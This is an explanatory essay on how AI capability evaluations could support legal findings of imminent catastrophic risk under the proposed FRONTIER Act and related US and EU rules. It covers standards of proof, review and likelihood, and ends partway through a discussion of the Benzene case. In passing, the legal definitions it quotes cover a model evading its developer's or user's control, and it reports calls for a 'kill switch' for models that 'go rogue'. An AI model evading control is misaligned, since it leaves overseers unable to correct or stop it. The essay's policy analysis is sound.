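# From AI Capability Evaluations to Legal Findings of Likely or Imminent Harm

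## What a capability evaluation reports and what a legal finding is

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or help a person do, in a domain such as virology or computer security. A legal finding is an official's written determination that the facts meet a statute's condition for action. Legislators increasingly want governments to be able to restrict an advanced AI model once an official finds that it poses a serious or imminent danger, and the official's evidence will be mostly test results. Whether a particular result can support a particular finding is partly a scientific question and partly a legal one.

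One section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a "frontier model" if the Secretary finds that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A frontier model is, roughly, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Representative Jay Obernolte and five colleagues introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. By that September, the tracking service LegiScan (2026) had recorded only its referral to two committees, so no official has yet made a finding under it.

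### The testers' terms

Developers usually run several evaluations of a model and analyze the results with the help of expert judgment, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of common practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Some evaluations are question sets that a computer can run and grade quickly. Others take longer and need people, such as specialists who probe the model for dangerous answers or novices who attempt laboratory work with the model's help. The simplest result is a success rate, the share of attempts at a test task that succeed under stated conditions. A model that breaks into 30 of 50 practice networks has a success rate of 60%.

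Uplift is the change in people's performance caused by access to a model. Testers measure it by giving two groups the same task and only one of them the model. If 10% of novices without the model complete a laboratory protocol and 25% of those with it do, the absolute uplift is 15 percentage points and the relative uplift is a factor of 2.5. The result depends heavily on what the unaided group may use. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of twelve companies' policies by the evaluation group METR, quotes the baselines in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies. OpenAI's policy measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's uses a world without generative AI. Testers who let the comparison group use last year's chatbots would probably find less uplift for the same model.

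Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails an exercise when it must answer in one go may pass when testers give it a command line and let it retry. Safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests for working malware, keep people from using a model's dangerous abilities. Testers often want to see what the model can do without them. Google DeepMind, for example, sets its capability thresholds at levels that may be dangerous "absent mitigation measures". A worrying score may therefore describe a version of the model that customers can't use.

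A threat model is a stated chain of events from an actor with access to the model to a defined harm. For example, an extortion gang uses the model to find a way into a hospital's network and locks the patient records, and people die because treatment stops. Without a threat model, an evaluation score measures only how the model performed on the test. In the practice the Frontier Model Forum describes, developers first work out such scenarios with experts in the field, mostly from historical data and projections of future model capabilities, and then design evaluations to fit them.

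### The lawyers' terms

The *Administrative Procedure Act*, passed in 1946, sets the general rules for American federal agencies. Its definitions in the U.S. Code count as an agency "each authority of the Government of the United States", with exceptions that include Congress and the courts. The Department of Commerce is an agency. The Supreme Court has held that the President is not one, as *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) notes. An agency that wants to stop a particular company from doing something issues an order. An emergency order temporarily restricts a product or activity before full proceedings are complete.

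The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of order. A provisional order requires only a "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk and lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary may renew it only on a fresh finding. Each finding must be in writing and give its factual basis and the principal reasons for it. If the Secretary has published methods that bear on the question, the Secretary must also apply them in a technical assessment before making the finding. Capability evaluations would most naturally be used in that assessment.

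The record is the evidence and reasoning before the agency when it decided, such as test reports, experts' memos and the developer's reply. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, a court reviews the decision on "the whole record". An evaluation run after the agency issues its order will not ordinarily affect whether the court upholds the order.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. The Department of Labor used to decide such cases in favor of the person claiming disability benefits, and Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner, won his claim with the help of that rule. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the rule in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). The Administrative Procedure Act puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of a rule or order", and the Court read this as a burden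 of persuasion, which requires more than producing some evidence. When the government wants to suspend a model, it is the proponent, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be. The default in American civil cases is a preponderance of the evidence, which the Code of Federal Regulations describes as enough to conclude that a claim is "more likely to be true than not true". In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court restated this default and gave three grounds for a higher standard: a statute requires it, a constitutional right requires it, or, in rare cases, the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual, such as stripping someone of citizenship.

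### Proof before the agency, review in court

The standard of review is how closely a court examines a finding that an agency has made. It is often worded like the standard of proof, and at least one agency has lost a case by confusing the two.

Francis Charlton, a lawyer who had left the Federal Trade Commission for General Foods, gave his new employer a confidential Commission document about an investigation of cereal makers. He denied knowing what was in it. The Commission suspended him from practicing before it for a year because it found "substantial evidence" for the charge, meaning evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. *Francis J. Charlton, Appellant, v. Federal Trade Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 1976) vacated the suspension, saying the Commission had "hopelessly confused two legal canons". Courts use the substantial-evidence test to review findings an agency has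 already made. The Commission had used it to make the finding itself, so it never decided whether the charge was more likely true than not. The court did not say the evidence was too weak, and it left the Commission free to reweigh the same record and reach the same result.

Five years later the Supreme Court drew the same distinction in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). The Securities and Exchange Commission had permanently barred a mutual fund manager from associating with any investment adviser, and he argued that such a heavy penalty required clear and convincing evidence. The Court held that Congress had already set the standard for formal agency hearings at a preponderance of the evidence. The agency must weigh the evidence and decide for the side with the stronger case, while a reviewing court may not reweigh it and asks only whether the record contains evidence that a reasonable mind might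 accept as adequate. The statute uses the words "substantial evidence" in both the rule for agencies and the rule for courts, and the Court concluded that Congress meant different things by them.

An AI developer facing a suspension would probably repeat Steadman's argument for a higher standard of proof. His case doesn't fully rule that argument out, because he raised no constitutional claim and the case concerned hearings "on the record", a phrase missing from the FRONTIER Act's hearing provision. Still, if a preponderance of the evidence was enough to end a man's career, a 90-day restriction on a product seems a weak reason to require more.

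Suppose the evidence on whether a model can carry out an attack unaided is mixed, and a reasonable analyst could reach either conclusion. An official may make the finding if they think the model probably can, but not if they think it probably cannot. Judges who would have decided differently must still uphold the finding if the reasoning is sound. Upholding an order therefore does not mean the court has ruled that the model is dangerous. A court can also strike down an order when the danger is real, because the agency explained its decision badly or skipped a required step.

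Courts apply the substantial-evidence test to agency decisions made after formal hearings. More generally, a court sets aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law", and the FRONTIER Act uses this second test for its final orders. Except for constitutional claims, courts would not review a provisional order until a final order followed.

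The bill is less clear about proof. At the administrative hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill's definitions don't include that phrase. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions only a burden of "justifying the order". "Adequate" comes from the courts' reasonable-mind formula, so government lawyers could argue that Congress had chosen a standard of proof lower than a preponderance of the evidence, which Congress is allowed to do. A developer's lawyers would reply by citing *Charlton*, where the judges could find no accepted standard of proof that low anywhere in American law.

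### From a score to a finding

Buhl, Sett and colleagues argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that a collection of relevant information about a model is not in itself a case that the model is safe. Someone has to state what level of risk is acceptable, why the evidence shows that the model meets it, and under what conditions the argument holds. The same applies to a case that a model is dangerous. An official who starts from test results must make three inferences: from the test score to real-world ability, from that ability to a probability of harm, and from that probability to whether the statute's wording is met.

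A model might solve 60% of a set of exercises that each require it to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden file.

The designers built those exercises to be solvable. A real company's network may have no comparable vulnerability, or its staff may notice the attempt, in which case 60% overstates how often the model would succeed. The figure could as easily be too low if the testers gave the model poor tools or too few tries. A reader cannot tell whether it is too high or too low without knowing how the exercises compare with real targets and how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance.

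Even if a model can break into ordinary business networks, harm on the scale these laws address still requires a person who wants to cause it, who can get past the safeguards, who could not have done as well without the model, and who picks a target whose failure would kill people or cause huge financial losses. The exercises don't measure any of these conditions, and developers don't treat them as if they did. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model may count as low risk if it cannot do something experts regard as a bottleneck for attackers. If it can, developers may add precautionary safeguards or run a fuller simulation of the attack. Developers therefore use such tests to rule out models that clearly lack the capability. An official who uses the same tests to prove danger is relying on them for more than developers do.

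Suppose analysts go beyond the evaluation and estimate a 2% chance per year that someone uses the model in an attack that kills a thousand people. That is 200,000 times the limit of one in ten million per year that Buhl and colleagues set for events of that size in a purely illustrative sketch. Yet 2% would fall far short under a statute that required the harm to be more likely than not. Whether the same estimate is high enough depends on what words such as "material" and "imminent" require, which laboratory tests can't determine. Under Title 5 of the U.S. Code, the reviewing court decides questions of law, including what a statute means.

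A score of 60% is the share of exercises the model completed, while the preponderance standard concerns how convinced an official is that a proposition is true. A score above half therefore doesn't by itself meet the standard. The proposition may be about a small chance. For example, an official can be quite sure that the yearly risk is 2%. A model with a success rate below half can still be dangerous. If it succeeds 5% of the time, it has a more than 90% chance of getting in at least once in fifty independent tries.

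The procedure determines who must supply the missing steps. In the safety cases that Buhl and colleagues recommend, the developer must supply them, and reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. At the hearing on an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary carries the burden instead, so if the record contains a score of 60% but no evidence tying it to real attacks, the developer ought to win.

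## The risk standards in AI laws and bills

Whether a record supports an order depends on the legal standard the order must meet, which varies widely among laws and bills. American states that have passed laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Federal bills would create a power to halt a model, but Congress has passed none of them. The European Union already has such a power, and the standard for using it is looser than the FRONTIER Act's.

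### Enacted laws

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), is the main American example, and later texts borrow its definition of catastrophic risk. The term means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

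In California, this definition mainly determines what developers must write about, and SB 53 gives the state no power to suspend a model. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must report it within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police. The 24-hour rule has no casualty threshold, so danger to one person is enough to trigger it. Such a low threshold is workable because a needless report places very little burden on the developer.

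New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the deployment ban and brought the text close to California's. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has enacted SB 315, which Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups with the California and New York laws as a closely related frontier-safety statute.

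Article 93 of the European Union's *AI Act* (2024) lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026, one year after the providers' duties took effect.

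The Commission may also request "mitigation measures" when its own evaluation of a model raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. A systemic risk is, roughly, one that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and could spread widely, with serious effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of casualties, and the Commission doesn't have to find that the harm is imminent or likely. Of all the texts discussed here, this one ties a capability evaluation most directly to a legal consequence.

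The phrase "serious and substantiated concern" qualifies only the request for mitigation measures. The clause on restricting or recalling a model is subject only to the article's general requirement that a request be "necessary and appropriate". A provider facing a recall would argue that the harsher measure must require at least as much evidence as the milder one, and the EU's general principle of proportionality would support that argument.

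### What the FRONTIER Act means by an imminent risk

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. The draft's frontier-oversight provisions became a separate bill seven weeks after it appeared, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. The sponsor of the new bill (H.R. 9925), Jay Obernolte, promised developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

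The bill's definition of catastrophic risk copies most of California's, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. But California's weapons clause covers "expert-level assistance", while the federal one covers assistance "that is not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons to the list. The change in wording matters to testers because they can measure expertise by comparing a model's answers with those of specialists, but to show that help isn't publicly available, they have to compare the model with whatever else an attacker could use, as an uplift study does.

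The bill is unclear about whether that comparison should include other AI models. It excludes information that people can already get from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model), so a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's chatbot that gives out the same information. But the weapons clause, which covers assistance, lacks that qualifier. If a model coaches a novice through a failed laboratory step and a free downloadable model can do the same, the developer could argue that such coaching is now publicly available. Every capable open model would then reduce the legal risk of all the others. The government would reply that the exclusion shows the drafters didn't mean to count other foundation models as public sources. That seems the better reading, though the drafters could settle this by repeating the qualifier in the weapons clause.

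An "imminent catastrophic risk" is "a present or impending catastrophic risk". "Present or impending" describes the risk, so the deaths or damage in the definition of catastrophic risk do not have to happen soon.

Suppose tests show that a widely available model gives novices real help in making a dangerous pathogen, and experts think an attempt would take two years of laboratory work. Any deaths would be at least two years away, but the risk is present now because someone could start today. Waiting until an attack was close could mean acting only after the model had already helped. Under the bill's wording, the Secretary of Commerce could act immediately if the risk was also foreseeable and material.

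A developer would object that this reading makes "imminent" almost redundant, since nearly every risk from a model already in use is present. The word would still exclude some cases, such as a danger analysts expect only from the next generation of models. Other parts of the bill also support the government. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing even a provisional order, and may skip this only if the imminence of the risk "forecloses" it. The drafters evidently expected some imminent risks to leave time for discussion. They also let the Secretary renew a final order every 90 days, so a risk can stay imminent for months without any harm occurring. A developer would rely on older statutes and cases, which often use "imminent" more strictly.

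### From referral to final order

The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. If the assessor determines that a model "fails to achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

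That referral depends on a cost-benefit test. Mitigation is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. In the earlier example, a 2% yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people averages 20 deaths a year. If the same model speeds up medical research enough to save 100 lives a year, an assessor who simply compares averages could decide that no referral is due. The Secretary's own finding involves no such comparison and requires no referral. The Secretary may act against any developer of a frontier model, including those too small to need an assessor.

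The Secretary can issue a provisional order before anyone has prepared a technical assessment. Even a final order needs one only "if the Secretary has published methods" that bear on the finding, and the section on emergency orders doesn't require the Secretary to publish any. Publishing methods would give the Secretary a settled way to interpret test results, but the Secretary would have to use it in every later case to which it applied. Without published methods, the Secretary could reason case by case but would probably find it harder to explain to a court why one model's score justified an order and another's didn't.

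The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in effect, and that period is short. A developer has 10 days after receiving a provisional order to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the application. The provisional order lapses seven days after that decision or 45 days after the developer received the order, whichever comes first. If a developer applies on day 5 and the Secretary rules on day 35, the government has until day 42 to complete its finding. Once the order lapses, the Secretary can't issue another provisional order against the same conduct unless the facts are materially different. Test results that take three months to gather would come too late unless testing began before the emergency.

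Together, one provisional and one final order could restrict a model for up to 135 days before any renewal. Instead of shutting a model down, the Secretary may limit the order to certain users, uses or means of access, or make it depend on whether particular safeguards are in place. If the evidence of danger comes from tests of a model without its safeguards, an order that forbids offering the model without them fits the evidence better than a total ban. The Secretary must also lift an order, in whole or in part, once the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. Violations carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations can lead to up to ten years in prison.

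### Models below the compute threshold

Only a model above the bill's threshold of 10^26 training operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, can trigger an emergency order. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If he counts operations as the bill does, the Secretary could not issue an emergency order against most of that year's Claude models, whatever their evaluations showed.

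The bill would also let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. Yet it requires the Under Secretary to choose a threshold that captures the models presenting catastrophic risk, and to take account of improvements in algorithms. Those improvements let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, which calls for a lower threshold. Unless it provides otherwise, an order against a covered model extends to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so the bill could still reach some small models.

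The European Union presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A legislature that wants to use evaluations to identify dangerous models has good reason to copy this second rule, because with only a fixed compute threshold, an official could not act on even an alarming test result if the model was trained with too little compute.

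### The other federal proposals

By early December 2026, Trahan had put forward a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, that the July bill would have overridden stronger state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but the revision leaves stronger state laws in force. Obernolte, who led the July bill, is not formally attached to the revision. The revised bill still relies on independent verifiers and gives the government power to block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

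Two newer proposals go further: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft, which Politico obtained in October. The table compares all three with the July FRONTIER bill.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | What allows the government to stop it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
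| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | An imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The lack of an approval, which every release needs | A regulator in the Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Unacceptable danger, judged before release; a separate emergency power | The Secretary of Commerce |
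| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators who certify themselves | A foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the 50-person or $1 billion line | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

Under MONITOR's licensing system, weak evidence would hurt the developer more than the government. A 60% score on practice break-ins might never prove that a catastrophe is imminent, but it could be a good reason to withhold approval until the developer explained it. Licensing therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer, as do the safety cases that Buhl and colleagues recommend. The drawback is that a harmless model may wait for approval because its developer can't yet prove it is harmless.

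The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. Officials could base a standard on test results, for example by requiring extra safeguards for any model that gives novices more than a stated amount of uplift. They would then have to connect test scores to real harm only once, when they wrote the standard, rather than again for each new model. The draft would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

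According to Hashim and colleagues, most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, while the Secretary's emergency power would begin almost at once. The emergency trigger would therefore matter most during that period. In her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs described it as a power to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". If the final text used her words, developers could argue that an "immediate danger" has to be closer in time than the FRONTIER Act's "present or impending" risk.

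Other members of Congress also want some power to stop models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were working on a bill with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. In October, Brett Guthrie, the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Going rogue would be an event already under way, so an official could establish it from logs and incident reports more easily than from a forecast based on test scores.

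### Anthropic's draft and the role of the judge

Anthropic's draft would have a federal court, rather than the executive branch, decide whether to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to petition the court and make a detailed case of its own, separate from the independent evaluators' findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to either the department or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). A judge who disagreed with a reasonable finding would therefore deny the petition, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require the judge to uphold the finding.

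The triggers also differ. In Politico's account, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, a shorter list than the FRONTIER Act's, which includes chemical and nuclear weapons. Both texts give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the verifier determines that the risk exists, while under Anthropic's draft they start when the evaluator completes the assessment. On that wording, an evaluator who discovered something alarming in the first week of a three-month assessment could wait until the end to report it.

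Hashim argues that the draft might make it harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market, partly because it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models on catastrophic-risk grounds. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft requires the judge to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public, but doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model available. This asymmetry is real but probably smaller than it looks, because the Commerce Department can't win without showing a risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage, so the judge will already have heard a great deal about the harm of leaving the model available. The instruction to consider the harm of a blocking order would matter most when the evidence was mixed.

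Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits, because they wouldn't need a license and the companies could pay them. If he is right, evaluators would seldom issue the imminent-risk reports that should prompt a petition to a judge. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said that the language overriding state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

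### The White House's Super Intelligence Force

The White House announced a Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 without waiting for Congress, and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Hashim and colleagues report that by early December the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. They also write that MONITOR's requirement of approval before release would, in effect, formalize the administration's current approach.

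None of the state laws described above gives a federal task force the authority to set such a deadline, and the federal bills aren't law. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The deadline is therefore legally binding only if some other law supports it. Companies may comply anyway, because they want government contracts or fear that officials will use other powers against them.

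The July FRONTIER bill would restrict this kind of improvisation by making the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. But the restriction depends on the government's stated reason. An official who required auditors as a general precaution, or who cited espionage, could say that the section didn't apply.

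### Fifty people and a billion dollars

Much of the public argument has been about the numbers. Anthropic's draft uses the same figures that California law has used since 2025. The figure of 50 describes the size of the harm that the model might cause, so the government can act before anyone dies. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics called the draft autocratic and said it let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts and put a price on human life.

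In a disclosure law, a high casualty threshold lets a developer leave a scenario with 40 deaths out of its published framework. In the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, it prevents the government from using the emergency power against that scenario, even if the deaths are nearly certain.

The best argument for a high number is the severity of the remedy. An emergency order can take a general-purpose product away from millions of people, and under the FRONTIER Act a developer ordinarily can't challenge a provisional order in court until a final one follows. Almost any capable model will at some point help someone commit a crime in which a person is hurt. If that were enough to justify an order, officials could suspend any company they disliked. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft with this fear in mind, after what he calls a capricious executive branch had targeted the company. Members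 of Congress from both parties raised a related worry in June 2026, when they asked what "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" lay behind the government's export controls on frontier AI, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. If the statute includes a number, the developer and the court can check an order against it.

The casualty threshold works badly when harm is spread out, because the FRONTIER Act counts only the casualties of "a single incident". For example, extortion gangs could use one model to attack 40 hospitals over a year, causing two patient deaths at each. That would total 80 deaths, but if each attack is a separate incident, none comes near the threshold. The alternative threshold of $1 billion might not help. It covers property damage or loss, and the bill excludes a fall in a company's share value. It is unclear whether the threshold covers income the hospitals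 lost while their systems were down.

Lowering the figure to ten people would leave that problem in place. Congress could instead let officials add up related incidents, or give them a milder power, such as requiring a specific safeguard, for harms below the threshold. Who makes the decision probably matters more than either number. The July FRONTIER bill and Anthropic's draft use the same thresholds, but Hashim considers the bill much stronger, largely because of who licenses the evaluators and who has to be convinced before a model is stopped.

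## How probable the harm must be

California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act set numerical thresholds for the size of a catastrophe but not for its probability. They require only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". An official applying those words to a model will have to argue largely from older statutes on pollution and workplace chemicals, whose wording courts have interpreted for half a century.

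### Five grades of likelihood

The strictest common wording requires the harm to be more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. The preponderance standard of proof uses the same phrase, but to describe how convinced the official must be.

The other wordings are looser, and judges have mostly explained them by comparing them with one another. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), a case about lead in gasoline, the D.C. Circuit contrasted a law against substances that "will endanger" health with the "more rigorous" test for suspending a pesticide in an emergency. To suspend one, the government must show a "substantial likelihood" of serious harm during the year or two that ordinary proceedings take. The court attached no percentage to that phrase, which probably requires more than a "significant risk", the term the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)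 had used for lead.

Since 1977, the Clean Air Act's section on vehicle emissions has covered pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". This wording allows for uncertainty twice, because a danger is a risk of harm rather than actual harm, and the EPA administrator need only reasonably anticipate the danger.

"Foreseeable and material" is the newest of these phrases in this setting. A harm is foreseeable, roughly, if a reasonable person would expect that kind of thing to happen. "Material" is harder to define, but securities law offers a comparison. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether merger talks that might fail are material to investors depends on the probability of the merger weighed against its size. If judges applied that test to AI, a risk could be material at a low probability because the harm would be so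 great. The comparison is imperfect, since materiality in securities law depends on what investors would want to know, and a company that must disclose something can keep selling its product.

| Wording | Where it applies | Does it set a probability? |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not (of the harm itself) | Laws that require probable harm | Yes, above 50% |
| Substantial likelihood | Emergency suspension of a pesticide | No |
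| Significant risk | EPA's lead rule; workplace chemicals | No, though three Supreme Court justices gave two examples |
| Reasonable anticipation of danger | Vehicle emissions under the Clean Air Act | No |
| Foreseeable and material risk | SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act | No, only a size of harm |

An official can therefore make most of these findings without calculating a probability. But without one, it is hard to explain why one model's risk is material and another's isn't.

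### How severity makes up for a low probability

In the early 1970s, refiners put more than 200,000 tons of lead into American gasoline each year, and car exhaust accounted for about 90% of the lead in the air. Everyone agreed that lead in high concentrations is poisonous, but people also took in lead from food, and children from old paint, so researchers could not isolate the effect of the exhaust. EPA found that the exhaust presented "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, especially children, and ordered refiners to cut lead in stages over five years. Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued that EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable.

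The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that a law against danger doesn't require proof that anyone will be hurt, since a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. The law doesn't require a fixed probability of harm either. The majority described danger as made up of "reciprocal elements of risk and harm, or probability and severity", so a small chance of a grave harm can be as much of a danger as a large chance of a lesser one.

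Applied to an AI model, the argument has these steps:

1. A law against danger lets the government act before the harm happens and without proof that it will.
2. How much danger there is depends on how bad the harm would be as well as on how probable it is.
3. So the worse the harm, the lower the probability that is enough.
4. The evidence shows that this model creates some probability of mass casualties.
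5. For a harm of that size, the probability is high enough.

*Ethyl* supports the general claims about danger, but an official has to prove the claims about the particular model. A test score alone is not enough to prove either kind of claim.

A developer could also argue that the general claims don't carry over to the FRONTIER Act. The judges in *Ethyl* stressed that Congress had considered requiring "specific findings" about the danger of a fuel additive but dropped the idea, which they took to mean that EPA could make a policy judgment about risk. They also noted that Congress had left out stricter phrases found elsewhere, such as "imminent and substantial endangerment". The FRONTIER Act requires a written finding that states its factual basis, and it requires the risk to be imminent. These differences give the developer a good argument for demanding firmer evidence, but a weaker one for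 treating severity as irrelevant, because neither requirement sets a minimum probability.

The majority described the probability needed as "inversely proportional" to the harm. Taken literally, this means that doubling the harm halves the probability needed. Suppose a 50% chance of 50 deaths is just enough to count as a danger. That is 25 deaths on average, so the probability needed for any other harm is 25 divided by the number of deaths. This works out to 2.5% for an attack that would kill a thousand people, one in 40,000 for an attack that would kill a million, and one in 320 million for the death of all eight billion people alive.

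The court limited this trade-off between severity and probability. In a footnote, it wrote that the trade-off "must be confined to reasonable limits" and cited an earlier case about the worst class of nuclear reactor accident. That accident was so improbable that the Atomic Energy Commission needed to give it only minimal attention in an environmental impact statement for a new reactor. The footnote implies a minimum probability below which severity no longer compensates, but the court didn't specify that minimum. The reactor case is also weak authority for a minimum, since it was about how much an agency had to write about an accident, not whether the government could act to prevent it.

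### Lake Superior and the choice of remedy

The judges in *Ethyl* relied heavily on the Eighth Circuit's *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), in which the evidence of danger was thinner. Reserve Mining processed iron ore on the shore of Lake Superior and discharged the waste into the lake, which supplied drinking water to Duluth and other communities. The waste contained fibers resembling asbestos. Asbestos workers had high rates of gastrointestinal cancer, and one medical theory was that they got it from swallowing fibers, but no one had shown that drinking such fibers had ever made anyone ill.

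The Eighth Circuit called the theory "acceptable but unproved" and the probability of harm low. It still held that the company was "endangering" health within the meaning of federal water pollution law, because the possible harm was cancer. The trial judge had ordered the plant to close immediately, but the appeals court gave the company a reasonable time to stop dumping in the lake. The evidence on breathing the fibers was stronger, so the court required the company to act promptly on its air emissions.

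Resources' *Compromise on Taconite* reports that the plant produced 12% of the country's iron ore. The court thought a danger that was neither "imminent" nor "certain" didn't justify the economic damage of closing the plant immediately. A low probability of harm was therefore enough for the court to order something, but not an immediate shutdown.

Congress has sometimes made the same adjustment in advance. In 1976, the D.C. Circuit read another section of the Clean Air Act to require proof that a pollutant actually harmed people before EPA could list it. Listing led to mandatory national standards that states had to meet on a timetable, and the court thought it reasonable to require firmer proof for such a disruptive step.

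The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary of Commerce to find an imminent catastrophic risk before issuing any emergency order, whether the order shuts a model down or only requires a filter on questions about viruses. The Secretary can choose a mild order when the evidence is weak, as the Eighth Circuit did, but the standard stays the same. If a lower probability were enough for the filter, an official could require it on the basis of worrying but inconclusive tests.

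### The Benzene case

In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually known as the Benzene case, the Supreme Court limited how agencies could argue from uncertainty. Benzene causes leukemia in workers exposed to large amounts of it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, without good evidence of what happened to workers at 10. It relied on a policy for all carcinogens, under which it presumed that no level was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and then set the limit as low as technology and the industry's finances allowed.

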